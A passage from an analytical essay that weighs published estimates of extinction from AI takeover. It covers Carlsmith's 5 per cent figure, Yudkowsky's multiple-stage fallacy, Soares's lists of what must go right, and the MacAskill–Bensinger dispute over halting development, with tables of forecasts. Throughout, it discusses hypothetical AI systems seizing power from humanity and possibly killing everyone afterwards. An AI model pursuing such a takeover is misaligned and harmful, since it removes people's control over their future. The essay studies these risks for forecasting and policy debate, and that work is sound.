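His 5 per cent differs from an estimate of the thesis in two ways. It includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070, and if they can, the figure rises to about 8 per cent. It also covers any drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which people could survive. If a quarter of takeovers left no survivors, as Greenblatt guesses, the 8 per cent would become about a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

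A low estimate is also a confident claim. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a reader pointed out that putting the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent means being about 95 per cent confident that there won't be one.

### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50 per cent chance, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Yudkowsky revisited this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. Prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of passing the other two, but Silver's numbers implied 25 per cent.

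Yudkowsky blames the method of dividing an outcome into stages, which he thinks people should avoid altogether. When people estimate the probability of a late stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier successes. If Trump had won four stages, for example, he would be a much stronger candidate than he looked in August. People also overlook other ways of reaching the same result. And because they dislike giving probabilities near 100 per cent, they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

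An example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of five steps has a 95 per cent chance of going badly, and if it is easy, each has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all five go badly is then 40 per cent. Each step on its own has a 72.5 per cent chance of going badly, and multiplying five such figures gives only 20 per cent. That calculation is too low because it ignores what earlier steps reveal about later ones. Four bad steps would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, which would raise the chance of a fifth to 92 per cent.

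So Yudkowsky's warning can double an estimate, but in this example the risk stays below 50 per cent because you gave alignment an even chance of being easy. To reach 90 per cent, you would have to start out about 90 per cent sure that alignment is hard.

One reviewer of the book probably made this mistake. He gave a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training would prevent catastrophic misalignment and, if it didn't, a 70 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem another way. After three further steps, his estimate of extinction or disempowerment came to 2.6 per cent. But if ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than he had thought, so his second figure looks too high. Lowering it to 40 per cent doubles his estimate, but only to 5.2 per cent.

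Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to his calling the method itself a fallacy. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time".

Soares makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people give every premise about 50 per cent so as to seem reasonably uncertain, they will reach 12.5 per cent with three premises and 1.6 per cent with six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares was on guard against the problem, but his own guesses still gave a lower figure with six premises (69 per cent) than with three (77 per cent), and he thought both were too low.

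However, Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and still got about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence in his favour, since by then he was used to his original answer. Better evidence comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4, as he reported in the Alignment Newsletter. Soares got 69 per cent from the same six premises, so the number of premises can't explain the difference. Soares and Shah disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people would correct their mistakes in time.

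### What has to go right

Soares's other reply is that survival also depends on a series of steps, so multiplying only the probabilities of the steps to disaster biases the estimate towards survival. He illustrates this with numbers that aren't his own. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75 per cent) and competent researchers who take the problem seriously (60 per cent). Humanity's chance of survival is then only 22.5 per cent.

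Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether people need all three. They might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still had a 20 per cent chance whenever any of the three was missing, its overall chance would rise from 22.5 to 38 per cent. He thinks some arguments do depend on many separate things. One example is a forecast that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It takes skill to work out how many separate uncertainties an argument has.

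Soares has since given a longer list of conditions for survival. A leading organisation would need a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would have to notice every lethal problem far enough ahead, and managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. He accepts that these successes are correlated, because a world competent enough for one would be more likely to manage the others. He also admits that adding items to the list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

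To be more than 90 per cent sure of ruin, Soares therefore has to be more than 90 per cent sure that people won't start handling AI much better than he thinks they handle everything else. He cites the response to COVID as evidence that they won't. Carlsmith points out that countries built far fewer nuclear power stations after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, even though those accidents were much smaller than the pandemic. The record is mixed, and Soares is far more confident than it justifies.

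Lists of dangers can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite of the fallacy Yudkowsky described. If a writer names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 65 per cent. By adding routes, the writer can bring the total as close to certainty as they like.

### From takeover to death

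These replies support the earlier steps most strongly. MIRI writes that the case for AI quickly outperforming humans has a "disjunctive character", because speed, mathematical ability or any of several other advantages would be enough. That is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities of these advantages together. But it concerns what an AI could do, and even if an AI were certain to defeat humans, we still wouldn't know what it would do with them afterwards.

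After a takeover, any one motive for sparing people could be enough to leave somebody alive, but extinction could also happen in several ways. Greenblatt counts both, as a fair estimate must, and still puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about 25 per cent.

Yudkowsky's point about updating also applies here, because an AI that has taken over is probably less kind than AIs in general. But not everything we learned from a takeover would be evidence that the AI will kill people. For instance, a very fast and capable AI would lose less time by sparing them. A takeover is therefore a poor analogy for Trump's first four victories, nearly all of which made the next one more likely.

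Soares's list of necessary successes has a similar gap. It describes what must go right for people to use AGI to make the future good, but failure might still leave survivors. A commenter objected that he had treated a failure of alignment and an existential catastrophe as the same thing. The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy can help defend a high estimate of the probability of takeover, but it doesn't justify the probability of about 98 per cent needed for the last step, from takeover to extinction.

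### A halt or the kitchen sink

William MacAskill and Rob Bensinger disagree about how to respond to such odds. Replying to Bensinger's defence of the book, MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gave 1 to 40 per cent as an example. He favours many technical and political measures that each help somewhat, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Bensinger defends a halt to the race for superintelligence. He had thought MacAskill was largely content with the way things were going, but MacAskill denied this.

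Bensinger applied the conjunction objection to the case for a good outcome. He argued that a race to superintelligence ends well only if many hopeful assumptions all hold, and that it "seems hard to be more than 90% confident in the whole conjunction". That would leave at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that he had never argued against a 10 per cent risk, and that the book's claim was far stronger.

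A commenter asked how a lot of small measures could ever add up to safety. The answer depends on how high the risk is to begin with. If each of three measures halved the odds of a takeover, together they would cut the odds to an eighth of their starting level.

| Risk at the start | After one measure | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 98% | 96% | 86% |

Real measures won't combine this neatly, but the table shows why the two sides misunderstand each other. Someone who starts at 20 per cent can reasonably hope that partial measures will remove most of the danger, while someone who starts at 98 per cent sees the same measures as almost useless, so only a halt seems worth pursuing.

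Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares failed to justify their book's central claim, that death is nearly certain. He also thinks they don't need that claim to support their policy, because much weaker ones would settle most of the practical decisions. Bensinger partly agreed. He said MIRI cares far more about whether governments should monitor computing power and be ready to slow or stop development than about whether the risk is 20 to 50 per cent or much higher. But he complained that MacAskill's review would hide how much the two sides had in common.

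Shlegeris is right that supporting a halt doesn't require near certainty. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify building superintelligence at this level of risk, and he supports global restraint until people understand how to build it safely. But he also wants safety research to continue, because he doesn't want to rely entirely on a very long pause. Near certainty matters mainly for the claim that nothing short of a halt is worth doing.

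Whether AI development can be halted is a separate question. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some countries might refuse, and call for strict monitoring and enforcement. They point to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. MacAskill thinks a ban is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could let laggards catch up while the leaders waited. He also worries that people told that only a ban can save them will give up. He describes a potential donor, rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, who thought the field was only about stopping AI and dismissed it as hopeless.

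A halt could also make other dangers worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting powerful models to governments or trusted companies may reduce some risks but can increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. Spreading the models widely does the reverse. The more likely an AI takeover is, the more risk of concentrated power it makes sense to accept to prevent it, so the size of the estimate still matters to anyone designing a treaty.

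### What researchers and forecasters expect

People often compare estimates that refer to different events. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording covers a future in which everyone survives but humans lose control, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, have usually put the risk below 1 per cent. But they badly underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to trust them less here.

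Estimates also cover different periods. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 will estimate a low risk for the next ten years even if they accept every step of Yudkowsky's argument.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| MacAskill | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not stated | 1–10% |
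| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not stated | 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| MIRI's leaders | Extinction, unless governments act | Not stated | Over 90% |

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. It is alarming because it is the chance that everyone dies within a single decade. If only one AI takeover in four left no survivors, and AI could kill everyone in no other way, his estimate would imply at least a 40 per cent chance of a takeover by 2036. He may instead think that takeovers would be deadlier than Greenblatt does.

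Paul Christiano has argued for longer than almost anyone against the claim that death would be nearly certain after an AI takeover. Yet in November 2026 he warned that AI could take over within three years. If his estimate of about 10 per cent for the next year applied to each of those three years, the risk of takeover would be about 27 per cent. Combined with Greenblatt's one-in-four chance that nobody survives a takeover, this would make extinction about 7 per cent likely by the end of 2029. That is less than a tenth of MIRI's figure, but it amounts to more than 500 million expected deaths from extinction alone.
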